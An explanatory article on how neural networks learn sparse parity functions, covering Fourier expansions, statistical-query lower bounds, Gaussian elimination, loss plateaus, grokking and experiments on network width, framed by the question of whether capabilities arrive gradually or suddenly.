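# Sparse parity learning and the staircase property as tests of gradual acquisition

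## The question, and the functions used to test it

A sparse parity is a function that takes a string of bits and returns a single bit that depends on only a few of them. Anyone who knows which bits matter can write the function in one line. A neural network learning it from examples usually does no better than chance for a long stretch of training, then becomes nearly perfect within a short time.

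The general question is whether a learning system must acquire a capability all at once if that capability rests on a compact algorithm. One argument that it must is that half of a short algorithm usually does nothing useful, so a learner shows no progress until it has the whole algorithm. The opposing argument is that networks learn through many small changes to their parameters, and small changes in a consistent direction should add up to visible progress somewhere. The answer bears on forecasts about AI. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on why advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that general intelligence has a "relatively simple core structure" and, separately, that fast capability gains seem likely. Nobody can write down that core, if it exists, but researchers can write down sparse parities, which are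 compact functions. They can therefore measure how a network acquires a sparse parity, and sometimes prove it.

### Parities

The input is n bits, x₁ to xₙ, each written as +1 or −1 instead of the usual 1 or 0. The k-sparse parity is the product of the bits in k secretly chosen positions. It is +1 when an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 when an odd number are, hence the name. Programmers know the same function as XOR.

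If n = 5, k = 3 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the label of an input is x₁x₃x₄. The input (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1) has the label (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1. Flipping x₂ or x₅ does not change the label. Flipping x₄ changes it to +1, and flipping x₁ as well changes it back to −1. Flipping any one relevant bit reverses the label, but the value of that bit alone gives no information about the label. For example, exactly half of the inputs with x₁ = −1 have the label +1.

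The learner sees inputs generated by fair coin flips, each with its label, and has to predict the labels of new inputs. In the five-bit case, there are 10 ways to choose three positions. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) includes training curves for n = 50 and k = 3, where there are 19,600 ways. That is still a small number for a computer, and it takes about 15 binary digits to specify one of them.

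### Training, and the plateau

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the bits as input and outputs a real number, whose sign is the predicted label. Accuracy is the share of inputs the network labels correctly; random guessing on a parity gives 50%. Accuracy is a poor guide for training because a tiny change to one weight normally changes no predictions. Training therefore reduces the loss, a measure of error that responds to small changes in the weights. A common choice is half the squared difference between the output and the label.

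Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to lower the loss. At each step the program draws a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, meaning the slope of the average loss on that batch with respect to every weight. It then shifts all the weights a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Barak and colleagues also allow weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

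A network with one weight illustrates this. Let the output be w·x₁, let the true label be x₁, and start from w = 0 with η = 0.1. The gradient of the squared-error loss is (w·x₁ − x₁)·x₁, which equals w − 1 because x₁ times itself is always 1. So w goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, on its way to 1, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405 to 0.328. Although the weight moves gradually, accuracy jumps to 100% after the first step, because any positive w gives the right sign.

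If the label is instead x₁x₂ and the network stays the same, the gradient becomes w − x₂. At w = 0, SGD increases the weight on half of the examples and decreases it equally on the other half, so the average update is zero. This network can't represent x₁x₂ with any weight, so its failure is no surprise, but the cancellation is a simple example of what makes parities hard for SGD.

In online training every batch contains new examples, so the network gains nothing by memorising them, and its training loss is practically the same as its loss on unseen inputs. When the training loss stays flat, the network's predictions for unseen inputs are therefore not improving.

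A plateau is a stretch of training in which loss and accuracy barely change. Barak and colleagues found that almost every kind of network they trained on sparse parities went through a plateau, followed by a rapid fall in error. Other tasks produce plateaus too. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, with the sums wrapping round at 17. They trained online, with 256 new sequences at every step. The loss stayed high and barely moved between about step 50 and step 150, then dropped suddenly.

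### Every function of bits is a sum of parities

Parities have a second use, as the pieces from which one can build every other function of bits. O’Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, starts from the larger of two bits, max(x₁, x₂), which equals

(1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) / 2

There are only four inputs to check:

| x₁ | x₂ | 1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | Half of that | max(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
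| +1 | +1 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2 | −1 | −1 |

The terms x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are each a parity of one or two bits, and the constant 1 counts as the parity of no bits. A parity used as a term in such a sum is called a monomial. Every function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of monomials in exactly one way. We can construct this sum from products that each pick out a single input. For an input (a₁, …, aₙ), the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2, for i from 1 to n, is 1 on that input and 0 on all others. Multiplying each product by the function's value at its input and adding the results gives a sum that equals the function everywhere. Expanding the brackets turns it into a weighted sum of monomials.

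The weight of a monomial is its Fourier coefficient, which equals the average over all inputs of the function multiplied by the monomial. This average is the correlation between the two. When both take only the values +1 and −1, the correlation equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The function max(x₁, x₂) agrees with x₁ on three inputs out of four, so its coefficient on x₁ is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, as in the formula.

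Two different monomials always have correlation zero. For example, the product of x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ is x₃, because each shared bit squared is 1, and x₃ averages to zero over fair coin flips. The product of any two different monomials keeps at least one bit, so it also averages to zero. A parity's expansion therefore has only one term. The parity has correlation 1 with itself and 0 with every other monomial, including those that contain nearly all the right bits.

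The majority vote of three bits, by contrast, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Each bit has correlation 1/2 with the majority, so it predicts the majority correctly 75% of the time. A learner that has found one relevant bit therefore already does better than chance.

### Three senses of "gradual"

"Gradual" can mean at least three things here, and a single training run can be gradual in one sense and not in another.

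Learning is gradual in behaviour when accuracy on the task rises steadily. Someone testing a model from outside can observe this, but the result depends on what counts as the task. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 two-bit parities at once, some much more frequent in the data than others. The loss on each parity collapsed abruptly at its own time, and the frequent ones tended to collapse first. The average loss over all 64 fell smoothly, and its decline was 22.6 times as wide as the typical single collapse. A broad capability can therefore improve smoothly even when each part of it is learned suddenly. Below, "gradual in behaviour" refers to one task at a time unless stated otherwise.

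Learning is gradual in the weights when the weights move steadily towards the solution, whether or not accuracy improves. SGD moves the weights at every step, even when it makes no progress, so telling progress from drift requires knowing at least some feature of the solution. This is easy with a parity, because the experimenter knows which bits are relevant and can watch the weights attached to them. Barak and colleagues called this kind of steady movement during a plateau "hidden progress".

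Gopalani and Hu found something similar in their Transformers. They tracked attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier number contributes to the one being computed, and measured what share of it fell on the numbers needed for the correct sum. That share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it was already rising while the loss was flat. Because that early rise could have been a coincidence, they also changed the attention directly. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training made the network converge sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it converge much later. So at least in this task, the slow change in attention is a large part of what the network needs before its loss can fall.

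Learning is gradual, part by part, when there are partial solutions that each lower the loss. The summing task has only a small one. Its first output is a copy of the first input, and the network gets this output right early in the plateau while it fails on the rest.

A second experiment by Minniti and colleagues provides a cleaner case. Each task combines two parities, one private to the task and one shared with other tasks. In the 0-and-1 notation, the answer is 0 when both parities are 1, and otherwise it is 1. The loss, measured in bits, is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the network's prediction. A network that has learned neither parity can still learn that the answer is 1 three times out of four, for a loss of about 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the private parity, it can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0, but when the parity is 1, both answers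 are equally likely, so the loss averages half a bit. In the plotted run, the loss paused near half a bit after the network had learned the private parity, and dropped sharply when it learned the shared one.

In this example, the learner acquired each part suddenly, so learning by parts need not look smooth. Learning the first part lowers the loss but does not improve accuracy. A learner that knows the private parity can be right at most 75% of the time, which is also the accuracy of always answering 1. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore miss this partial solution.

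With a single parity, the loss registers nothing either. Take the three-bit parity x₁x₂x₃ and a predictor that has correctly found x₁ and x₂ but not x₃, and so answers x₁x₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label x₁x₂x₃ | Prediction x₁x₂ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
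| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |

Predicting x₁x₂ gives the right label on four of the eight inputs, the same as chance. Every other rule that predicts +1 or −1 from x₁ and x₂ alone is also right half the time, because whatever values they take, the label is +1 for one value of x₃ and −1 for the other. If the rule can output any number g, its average squared-error loss is (1 + the average of g²)/2, which is smallest when g is always 0. A network that has learned nothing and outputs 0 therefore has a loss of 1/2, while one that outputs x₁x₂ has a loss of 1, even though it has found two of the three relevant bits.

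This is why learning by parts fails on a parity. A learner that tests candidate sets of bits by their accuracy gets no sign that it is close until it finds the exact set. This failure depends on the inputs being fair coin flips. If x₃ were +1 on 80% of inputs, x₁x₂ would match the parity x₁x₂x₃ 80% of the time, and the learner would have a partial solution. The failure also depends on the parity being the whole target function. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) studied sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term that a network learns helps it to learn the next.

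## Why a short description does not make a function easy to find

A learner that gets no credit for a partly correct parity has to tell the right set of bits apart from every other set. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets, and naming one takes 15 binary digits. With 10 relevant bits out of 100, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³, and naming one takes 44 binary digits. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of sets that can be named, so a description about three times as long allows for nearly a billion times as many candidates.

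### Description, examples and computation

The number of examples a learner needs in principle grows as slowly as the length of the description. A wrong parity agrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. If there are N candidates, the expected number of wrong ones left after m examples is (N − 1)/2ᵐ. For a parity of 3 bits out of 50, this number falls below 0.001 after 25 examples, and for 10 bits out of 100, after 54. Barak and colleagues put the requirement at about k log n examples for a parity of k bits out of n.

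Those examples determine the answer, but finding it still takes computation. The obvious method is to test every candidate against the examples. The table is based on a computer that tests a million candidates a second.

| Relevant bits | Candidates | Binary digits to name one | Examples needed | Time to test all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 19,600 | 15 | 25 | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 of 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 54 | 200 days |
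| 20 of 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 69 | 79 | 17 million years |

A function can therefore be far too hard for this method to find, even though 69 bits are enough to specify it and 79 examples are enough to identify it. Whether a learner can do better depends on how it uses the examples.

### What averages over examples can reveal

Gradient descent learns from averages over examples. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defined a general class of learners that work this way. A statistical query (SQ) learner submits a query, which is a function of an input and its label, along with a tolerance τ. It receives the average of that function over all inputs, with an error of up to τ, but never sees individual examples. Estimating the average to within τ from real examples takes roughly 1/τ² of them, so a small tolerance requires many examples.

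Each entry of a gradient is the answer to a statistical query, because it is the average, over a batch, of some function of the input and the label. One step of training a network with 1,000 weights therefore amounts to 1,000 queries, and the batch size sets the tolerance.

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) learner can query only correlations between the label and functions of the input. This restriction makes no real difference for parities on fair coin flips. Since the label y is +1 or −1, any statistical query can be written as a(x) + y·b(x), where a is half the sum of the query's values for the two labels and b is half their difference. The average of a(x) does not depend on which bits are relevant, and the learner can compute it without labels. The learner therefore gets information about the relevant bits only from the average of y·b(x), which is the correlation between b and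 the target parity.

The lower bound on the number of queries follows in five steps.

1. Two different parities have correlation zero, because their product always keeps at least one bit.

2. Suppose b takes values between −1 and +1. Call the N candidate parities p₁ to p_N, and let cᵢ be the correlation of b with pᵢ. The average of (b − c₁p₁ − … − c_N p_N)² cannot be negative. When we expand the square, the products of different parities vanish by step 1, leaving the average of b² minus the sum of all the cᵢ². The average of b² is at most 1, so the squared correlations add up to at most 1.

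3. At most 1/τ² candidates can therefore have a correlation with b larger than τ in size. If τ is 0.1, that means at most 100 candidates, however many there are in total.

4. For every other candidate, zero is a permissible answer to the question "what is the correlation of b with the label?" A learner that receives the answer zero can rule out at most 1/τ² candidates.

5. After T such answers the learner has ruled out at most T/τ² candidates. To be left with only one, it needs T/τ² to be at least N − 1.

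With τ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 196 queries to find a parity of 3 bits out of 50, and about 170 billion for 10 out of 100. Lowering τ to 0.01 reduces these minimums to about 2 and 1.7 billion, but estimating each average then takes about 10,000 examples instead of 100. For a fixed k, the number of candidates grows in proportion to nᵏ, so T/τ² must grow at least that fast. As Barak and colleagues note, SQ algorithms essentially cannot do much better than trying every subset.

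In training, this means a gradient of limited precision can distinguish only a few of the possible secrets from the rest. For nearly all secrets, the network would receive the same update, to within the noise.

Kearns proved a version for parities on any subset of the n bits. If one of these 2ⁿ parities is chosen at random, the true answer to any fixed query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². For 50 bits, the standard deviation is at most about 0.000000015. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about efficient computation, such as P ≠ NP.

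Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, expressed the same difficulty as a property of a class of functions, which they called cross-predictability. It is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For k-sparse parities it equals 1/N, because the correlation is 1 if both draws give the same parity and 0 otherwise. They believe that labels for images and sounds are rarely this hard to learn. For example, the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, and a random network probably already correlates somewhat with that pixel.

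### The treasure island

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has written about why gradient-based learning fails on parities, illustrates the problem with a treasure hunt. A billion-dollar treasure is buried on a large desert island, and a hermit offers to sell the searcher a box with a button. Each press produces the word "warmer" or "colder". The word is true with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and otherwise the box picks one at random. Vaintrob asks whether the box is worth a dollar.

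It is not, even though its output is correct very slightly more often than a coin flip. Detecting a bias that small takes on the order of 2²⁰⁰ presses, or about 10⁶⁰. Parities are closely analogous. By step 2 above, the squared correlations of a query with 2ⁿ candidates average at most 1/2ⁿ, so a typical correlation is no larger than 2⁻ⁿᐟ², which is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for 200 bits.

Vaintrob presents the argument as an informal sketch, and it applies to secrets drawn from all 2ⁿ subsets. A sparse parity gives a much stronger signal. For 3 bits out of 50, the typical correlation can be as large as 1/140, which a batch of about 20,000 examples would reveal. For 10 bits out of 100, it is at most about one in four million.

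The sketch also assumes that every update contains a fair amount of noise. Without that assumption, its conclusion that any network of reasonable size must fail is false. Abbe and Sandon showed that exact SGD can learn parities from carefully chosen starting weights, which in effect make the network carry out another algorithm. They also showed that with full gradient descent, exponentially small noise on the gradients is enough to make learning fail.

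The box also differs from training in that it stays equally unreliable however close the searcher gets. In training, each update changes the network and therefore the next gradient, so a weak signal can grow. Barak and colleagues concluded that SGD amplifies a small initial signal in this way when it learns sparse parities.

### Solving for the secret with linear equations

A learner that can look at single examples can find the relevant bits far more quickly by solving linear equations. Let xᵢ be the value of bit i, either 0 or 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if it is not. The label is then s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ, where 1 + 1 counts as 0, so each example gives one linear equation in the unknowns s₁, …, sₙ.

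Take three bits and three examples: 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1, and 111 has the label 0. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The relevant bits are 1 and 3.

This is Gaussian elimination, the method that schools teach for ordinary simultaneous equations. Abbe and Sandon calculate that it needs slightly more than n random examples. The work grows roughly as n³, which for 100 bits means about a million elementary steps. It finds 20 relevant bits out of 100 in well under a second, while testing candidates would take 17 million years. Finding 10 relevant bits out of 100 takes it just as long, because it makes no use of sparsity.

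Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid. Each square was black or white at random, and the label gave whether the number of black squares was even or odd. Gaussian elimination would need fewer than 200 of those images to find the rule. The network learned to label the training images correctly, but did no better than guessing on new ones.

Gaussian elimination combines individual examples, so it is not an SQ method. Adding the equations for 110 and 111 isolates s₃ only because the learner knows both inputs and both labels exactly. An average over thousands of examples loses that information.

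The same feature makes the method fragile. If noise flips 5% of the labels at random, each sum of equations combines the errors of all the equations in it, and a sum of 50 equations has the correct right-hand side only 50.3% of the time. One remedy is to keep drawing fresh batches of examples until every label in a batch is correct. With 100 bits, the chance that 100 labels are all correct is about 0.6%, so a few hundred attempts would probably be enough. With 1,000 bits, the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is about 5 in 10²³.

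Flipping 5% of the labels has little effect on averages. It shrinks every correlation with the label by a tenth, which about a quarter more examples can offset. Kearns defined SQ learners because of this robustness, and he proved that any class of functions they can learn efficiently can also be learned efficiently from noisy labels.

No known method learns noisy parities as fast as elimination learns clean ones. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives an algorithm that runs slightly faster than exponential time. It runs in polynomial time if the parity depends only on the first O(log n × log log n) bits. This proved that some noisy problems can be solved efficiently, though not by any SQ learner. For sparse parities with unknown positions, Barak and colleagues report a widespread belief that even a very low rate of noise forces the computation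 to grow as n to a power proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this conjecture, which, unlike the SQ bound, has not been proved.

### A gradient method that reaches the bound

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a gradient method called sign SGD comes close to the lower bound, so the bound is not far below what a real training method can achieve. Sign SGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Each weight moves up or down by the same fixed amount, or does not move if the size of its gradient is below a threshold. Weight decay then shrinks all the weights a little.

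Their network has a single hidden layer. Each neuron multiplies the input bits by its weights, adds up the results, and raises the sum to the k-th power. The output adds or subtracts the neurons' values according to signs that stay fixed throughout training. For k = 2, powers are enough to produce a parity, since

(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂

Training maximises the correlation between the output and the label, starting from weights randomly set to +1 or −1. On the first step, the average gradient on a relevant bit has size k factorial. On an irrelevant bit it is exactly zero, because a nonzero value would require a product of k + 1 different bits, and the gradient contains powers only up to k − 1.

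A single example does not show this contrast. The weighted sum of n random bits is usually about √n in size, so one example's gradient is roughly k × n⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ², which is mostly noise. Averaging over B examples divides the noise by √B. The contrast becomes visible once B is around nᵏ⁻¹, and Kou and colleagues use batches of that size multiplied by some logarithmic factors. The irrelevant weights then shrink toward zero in a number of steps proportional to log n.

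Each example supplies a gradient entry for each of a neuron's n weights, so the total number of queries is about nᵏ. That matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends only on k. An earlier proof by Barak and colleagues needed about nᵏ⁺¹ examples. The set-up is unusual because the designer must know k in advance to choose the power, and because the batches are enormous. But the result shows that gradients are not much worse than other statistical queries for this problem, so the large number of queries comes from relying on averages at all.

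### Hard to learn without bad local minima

An older explanation for failures of gradient descent is that training can get stuck in a local minimum of the loss. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights. Training moves downhill, so it can end in a hollow where every small step leads up, even though there is lower ground elsewhere. One might guess that half-learned parities are hollows of this kind.

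In September 2026, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues proved in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that hard problems need not have traps in their loss landscapes. They studied tree tensor networks, which arrange small units in a tree. Each unit multiplies the signals from the units below it, in combinations set by its weights, and passes the result upwards. If every unit computes the XOR of its two inputs, the tree computes the parity of all the bits. Because these networks can express every parity, Kearns's theorem applies to them, and gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in polynomially many steps.

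The loss landscape nevertheless has no bad local minima among minimum-norm points, which are the weights with the smallest sum of squares that produce a given function. A computer-checked proof establishes this for every target the network can express. If training in infinitely small steps starts at a minimum-norm point, it stays among such points. Even from other points that fall short of the target, some path always leads to lower loss without the loss rising along the way.

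The difficulty can instead come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Furman and colleagues examined the parity of all n bits at the point where every weight is 1/2. They call this state halfway learned, though its output is an even split between 0 and 1 for every input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times rⁿᐟ²⁺¹. For 32 bits that is r¹⁷, so dividing the distance by 10 divides the limit by 10¹⁷.

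A path of decreasing loss leads to the parity, but it is almost perfectly flat near this saddle point. The paper suggests such saddles as a possible reason parities are hard to learn, but its proof does not show that training runs pass close enough to them to be delayed.

### Evolution as a learner

The bound extends beyond neural networks to the model of evolution in Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009), which treats natural selection as a restricted form of learning. In the model, an organism's genome encodes a function from circumstances to responses, and some ideal function gives the best response to each circumstance. Mutation produces variants, and selection favours those whose responses agree more often with the ideal. As *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* explains, the only feedback is an aggregate over life experiences. A lineage never receives the correct answer for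 a single occasion, so it cannot use Gaussian elimination, which calculates with such answers.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the functions evolvable in this model are the ones that CSQ learners can learn efficiently (summarised in Kanade 2011, *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*). Parities are therefore not evolvable, and Valiant had already observed that this holds even when all circumstances are equally likely. If survival depended on the parity of ten particular bits, an organism that responded to the parity of nine of them would be no fitter than one that responded at random.

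## Experiments in which networks learn sparse parities

The lower bound on queries sets a minimum amount of work but doesn't show whether ordinary training can learn a parity at all. Kou and colleagues came close to the minimum with a network designed around k. Barak and colleagues trained about 100 million networks, most of them fairly small, to see what happens without such tailoring.

### Which networks succeed

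The main experiment covers fifteen kinds of network. Six have one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. Three of these use ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In the other three, each neuron raises the sum to the k-th power. Eight kinds consist of a single neuron whose output rises and falls as the sum grows, for example as a sine wave, so that one neuron can represent a whole parity. The last multiplies k weighted sums together.

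Barak and colleagues trained each kind of network online on parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits out of 10, 20 and 30. They used batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three ways of drawing the random starting weights, and three loss functions. For each combination they tried four learning rates, with 25 runs at each. A run succeeded if the network labelled all 8,192 test inputs correctly within 100,000 steps. In every combination, at least one learning rate led to success in 20% or more of its runs.

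That standard is lenient, since five successes out of 25 at the best of four learning rates are enough. The result shows that the ability is widespread, but it is weaker evidence that the ability is dependable. Larger batches generally made training more dependable. Three other kinds of network met the standard only with batches of at least 16. Two of them had just k hidden neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity. The third, a simplified Transformer, learned at most a few of the smallest cases without Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

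The published training curves for 3 relevant bits out of 50 come from eight set-ups, including a ReLU network with 10 hidden neurons, a single sine neuron and a Transformer. Most show a plateau followed by a sudden fall in error. In some networks with a hidden layer, the error falls in several stages because different neurons pick out the relevant bits at different times.

Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict their parity, but those stairs are still possible because a network that has found all three bits can combine them imperfectly. For instance, the opposite of the majority vote of three bits matches their parity on 75% of inputs. Intermediate accuracy therefore requires an output that already depends on every relevant bit.

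### Evidence against blind search

Barak and colleagues made several observations that do not fit the idea that the network acquires the parity by luck. In that account, the slight noise that random batches add to each SGD step makes the weights wander at random throughout the plateau until they happen to land near a solution, so the plateau contains no progress.

In a million runs, some took much longer than the median time to succeed, but none took much less. Blind search would have produced some early successes. If each step were an independent guess with the same small chance of being right, success would be more likely on the first step than on any later one, and about 0.7% of runs, or nearly 7,000 in a million, would finish within a hundredth of the median time.

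The time a network took to learn the parity depended mainly on its starting weights. When Barak and colleagues repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples, the loss curves and finishing times were similar, but both varied greatly when the starting weights changed. If noise in the batches were driving a search, different examples should have led to very different times.

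The way learning time grows with n and k also suggests that the networks do not search blindly over weights. Standard starting weights do not favour functions of a few bits, and the chance that they lie close to a solution shrinks exponentially with n, so a blind search should take exponentially long in n, even for small k. The measured times, for small n, instead grew as n to a power proportional to k. This does not rule out a random search over sets of k bits, whose time would grow in the same way, but such a search would have produced early successes.

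Another test is to vary the network's width, the number of neurons in its hidden layer. If neurons searched independently for the right set of bits, a thousand of them should need about a thousandth of the time that one needs. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million on 3-bit parities with n = 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. For n = 50, the widest network had about 150 neurons for each of the 19,600 candidate sets. Even so, the time to success levelled off at large widths. Extra neurons helped mainly by making very slow runs rarer.

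As n increases, training time starts to grow faster than the power law fitted to small cases, at least with a constant learning rate. Exhaustive search would not show this slowdown, so it is more evidence against exhaustive search as the explanation. But it also limits the main result, because training comes near the lower bound only on small problems. Barak and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the weights drift and change the signal in the gradient before the network has finished averaging that signal to find which bits matter.

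### Learning from labels that are 49% wrong

Barak and colleagues also trained networks of 100 ReLU neurons on parities of 3 bits out of 50, with some labels flipped at random. Even with 49% of labels flipped, the networks found the relevant bits and reached high accuracy on clean labels. Training took far more steps, especially with small batches. At a constant learning rate, accuracy did not always settle at 100%.

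At that noise level, averaging needs about 2,500 times as many examples to reveal the same correlations, which is still feasible. Gaussian elimination needs a batch with no wrong labels, and the chance that even 50 labels in a row are correct is about 2 in 10¹⁵. The experiment therefore also rules out the already unlikely idea that the networks carry out elimination.

### Memorising first, generalising later

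All the runs so far used online training. On a fixed training set, a network often memorises the examples first and learns the parity much later, a pattern known as grokking.

Barak and colleagues trained networks of 100 ReLU neurons on fixed training sets of different sizes. With a large set, training and test accuracy stayed close together, and with a very small one, training failed. Grokking appeared at sizes in between, over a range that depended on weight decay. Stronger decay let networks generalise from fewer examples, but too much decay kept them from fitting even the training set.

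In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples of a 3-bit parity with n = 40. About 24 examples would normally be enough to identify the parity, but the networks' test accuracy stayed at chance even after they had fitted all the training examples, and only later jumped to 100%. The researchers examined which neurons were responsible for the networks' predictions before and after this jump.

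Merrill and colleagues identified the neurons a network needed by removing the ones with the smallest incoming weights for as long as its predictions stayed the same. During memorisation, the network needed a large share of its neurons. When test accuracy jumped, the number needed fell by orders of magnitude, and in five runs it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. Until shortly before the jump, these few neurons had incoming weights of about the same size as the rest. Their weights then grew rapidly while those of most other neurons decayed.

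Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises. Their explanation relies on weight decay. Once the network fits the training examples, the loss is almost zero and barely changes the weights, so decay begins to remove weights that are not needed to fit the examples. The measurements establish the order of events, but Merrill and colleagues did not intervene to test their interpretation that the growth of a few neurons causes the jump.

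The final size hints at what the network computes. Eight neurons are enough to recognise each of the eight patterns of three bits, and Merrill and colleagues also found a design with six. An even smaller network exists. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and let R(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then the parity equals

1 + 2R(s − 1) − R(s + 1) − R(−s − 1)

For s = 3, 1, −1 and −3, this gives the correct values 1, −1, 1 and −1. The formula is the most compact solution, with only four neurons, one of which is constant. Training produced a compact solution, but none of the five runs produced this one.

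More recent work indicates that the slow part of this process begins well before test accuracy rises. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied several grokking tasks, including the same 3-of-40 parity. They treated the last layer of weights as a readout and the earlier layers as an encoder that turns the input into features. The readout adapted quickly to the training examples. The encoder's features improved gradually from early on, but at first they were not good enough to support generalisation. These measurements count against an earlier account in which features barely change until a late switch to a different mode of learning.

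### Trading width for examples

The number of examples, the size of the network and the length of training can partly replace one another. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, derived this from the query bound. Weights and steps together set the number of queries, and examples set their precision. For a run to succeed with probability δ, the product

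weights × steps × examples

must be at least about δ/2 times the number of candidate parities, ignoring logarithmic factors. A large network can therefore get by with fewer examples, and a small one can make up for its size with more data or more steps. Luck matters too. A set-up that needs to succeed in only 1% of runs has a minimum a hundred times lower than one that must always succeed.

Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 experiments to test whether real training can exploit these trade-offs, which the bound does not guarantee. They used parities of 3 and 4 bits with n from 50 to 300, networks of 10 to 100,000 ReLU neurons, and training sets of 100 to a million examples. They ran each setting 50 times and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

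Wider networks did better throughout. At some training-set sizes, narrow networks failed in every run while wide ones succeeded in every run. This goes against the older expectation that a network with more capacity to memorise will generalise worse. Wider networks also needed fewer training steps.

That may seem to contradict the levelling-off with width that Barak and colleagues found. Edelman and colleagues propose an explanation: neurons need different numbers of examples depending on their starting weights. A wide network is more likely to contain a few neurons with favourable starting weights, sometimes called lottery tickets, though these neurons still have to learn the relevant bits through gradients. Width therefore amounts to a search over starting weights, and it helps most when examples are scarce. With unlimited new examples, less favourable neurons can also learn.

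Their proof applies the idea to a network in which each neuron starts with weights on only s randomly chosen bits. If those s bits include all k relevant ones, the number of examples the neuron needs to tell relevant from irrelevant bits scales as sᵏ⁻¹ instead of nᵏ⁻¹. For k = 4, n = 100 and s = 10, this reduces the number of examples by a factor of 1,000. But only about one neuron in 19,000 starts with weights on all four relevant bits, so the network must be very wide.

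In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, starting each neuron on just two bits worked best, for reasons they do not fully understand. A neuron that happens to start on two relevant bits has fewer left to find. To check that particular neurons matter, they trained 100 such neurons on a parity of 5 bits out of 50 and kept the five that ended with the largest weights. When they reset these five to their starting weights and trained them alone, the small network learned quickly. Most sets of five neurons with new random weights did not.

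### Shortening the delay

The wait before generalisation seems to depend on the training method as well as the function being learned. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,000 examples of a parity of 3 bits out of 40, using 20 runs per version. The standard network fitted every training example by epoch 70 on average, where an epoch is one pass through the training set, and reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 137. With seven added mechanisms, the network reached these points at epochs 16 and 18.

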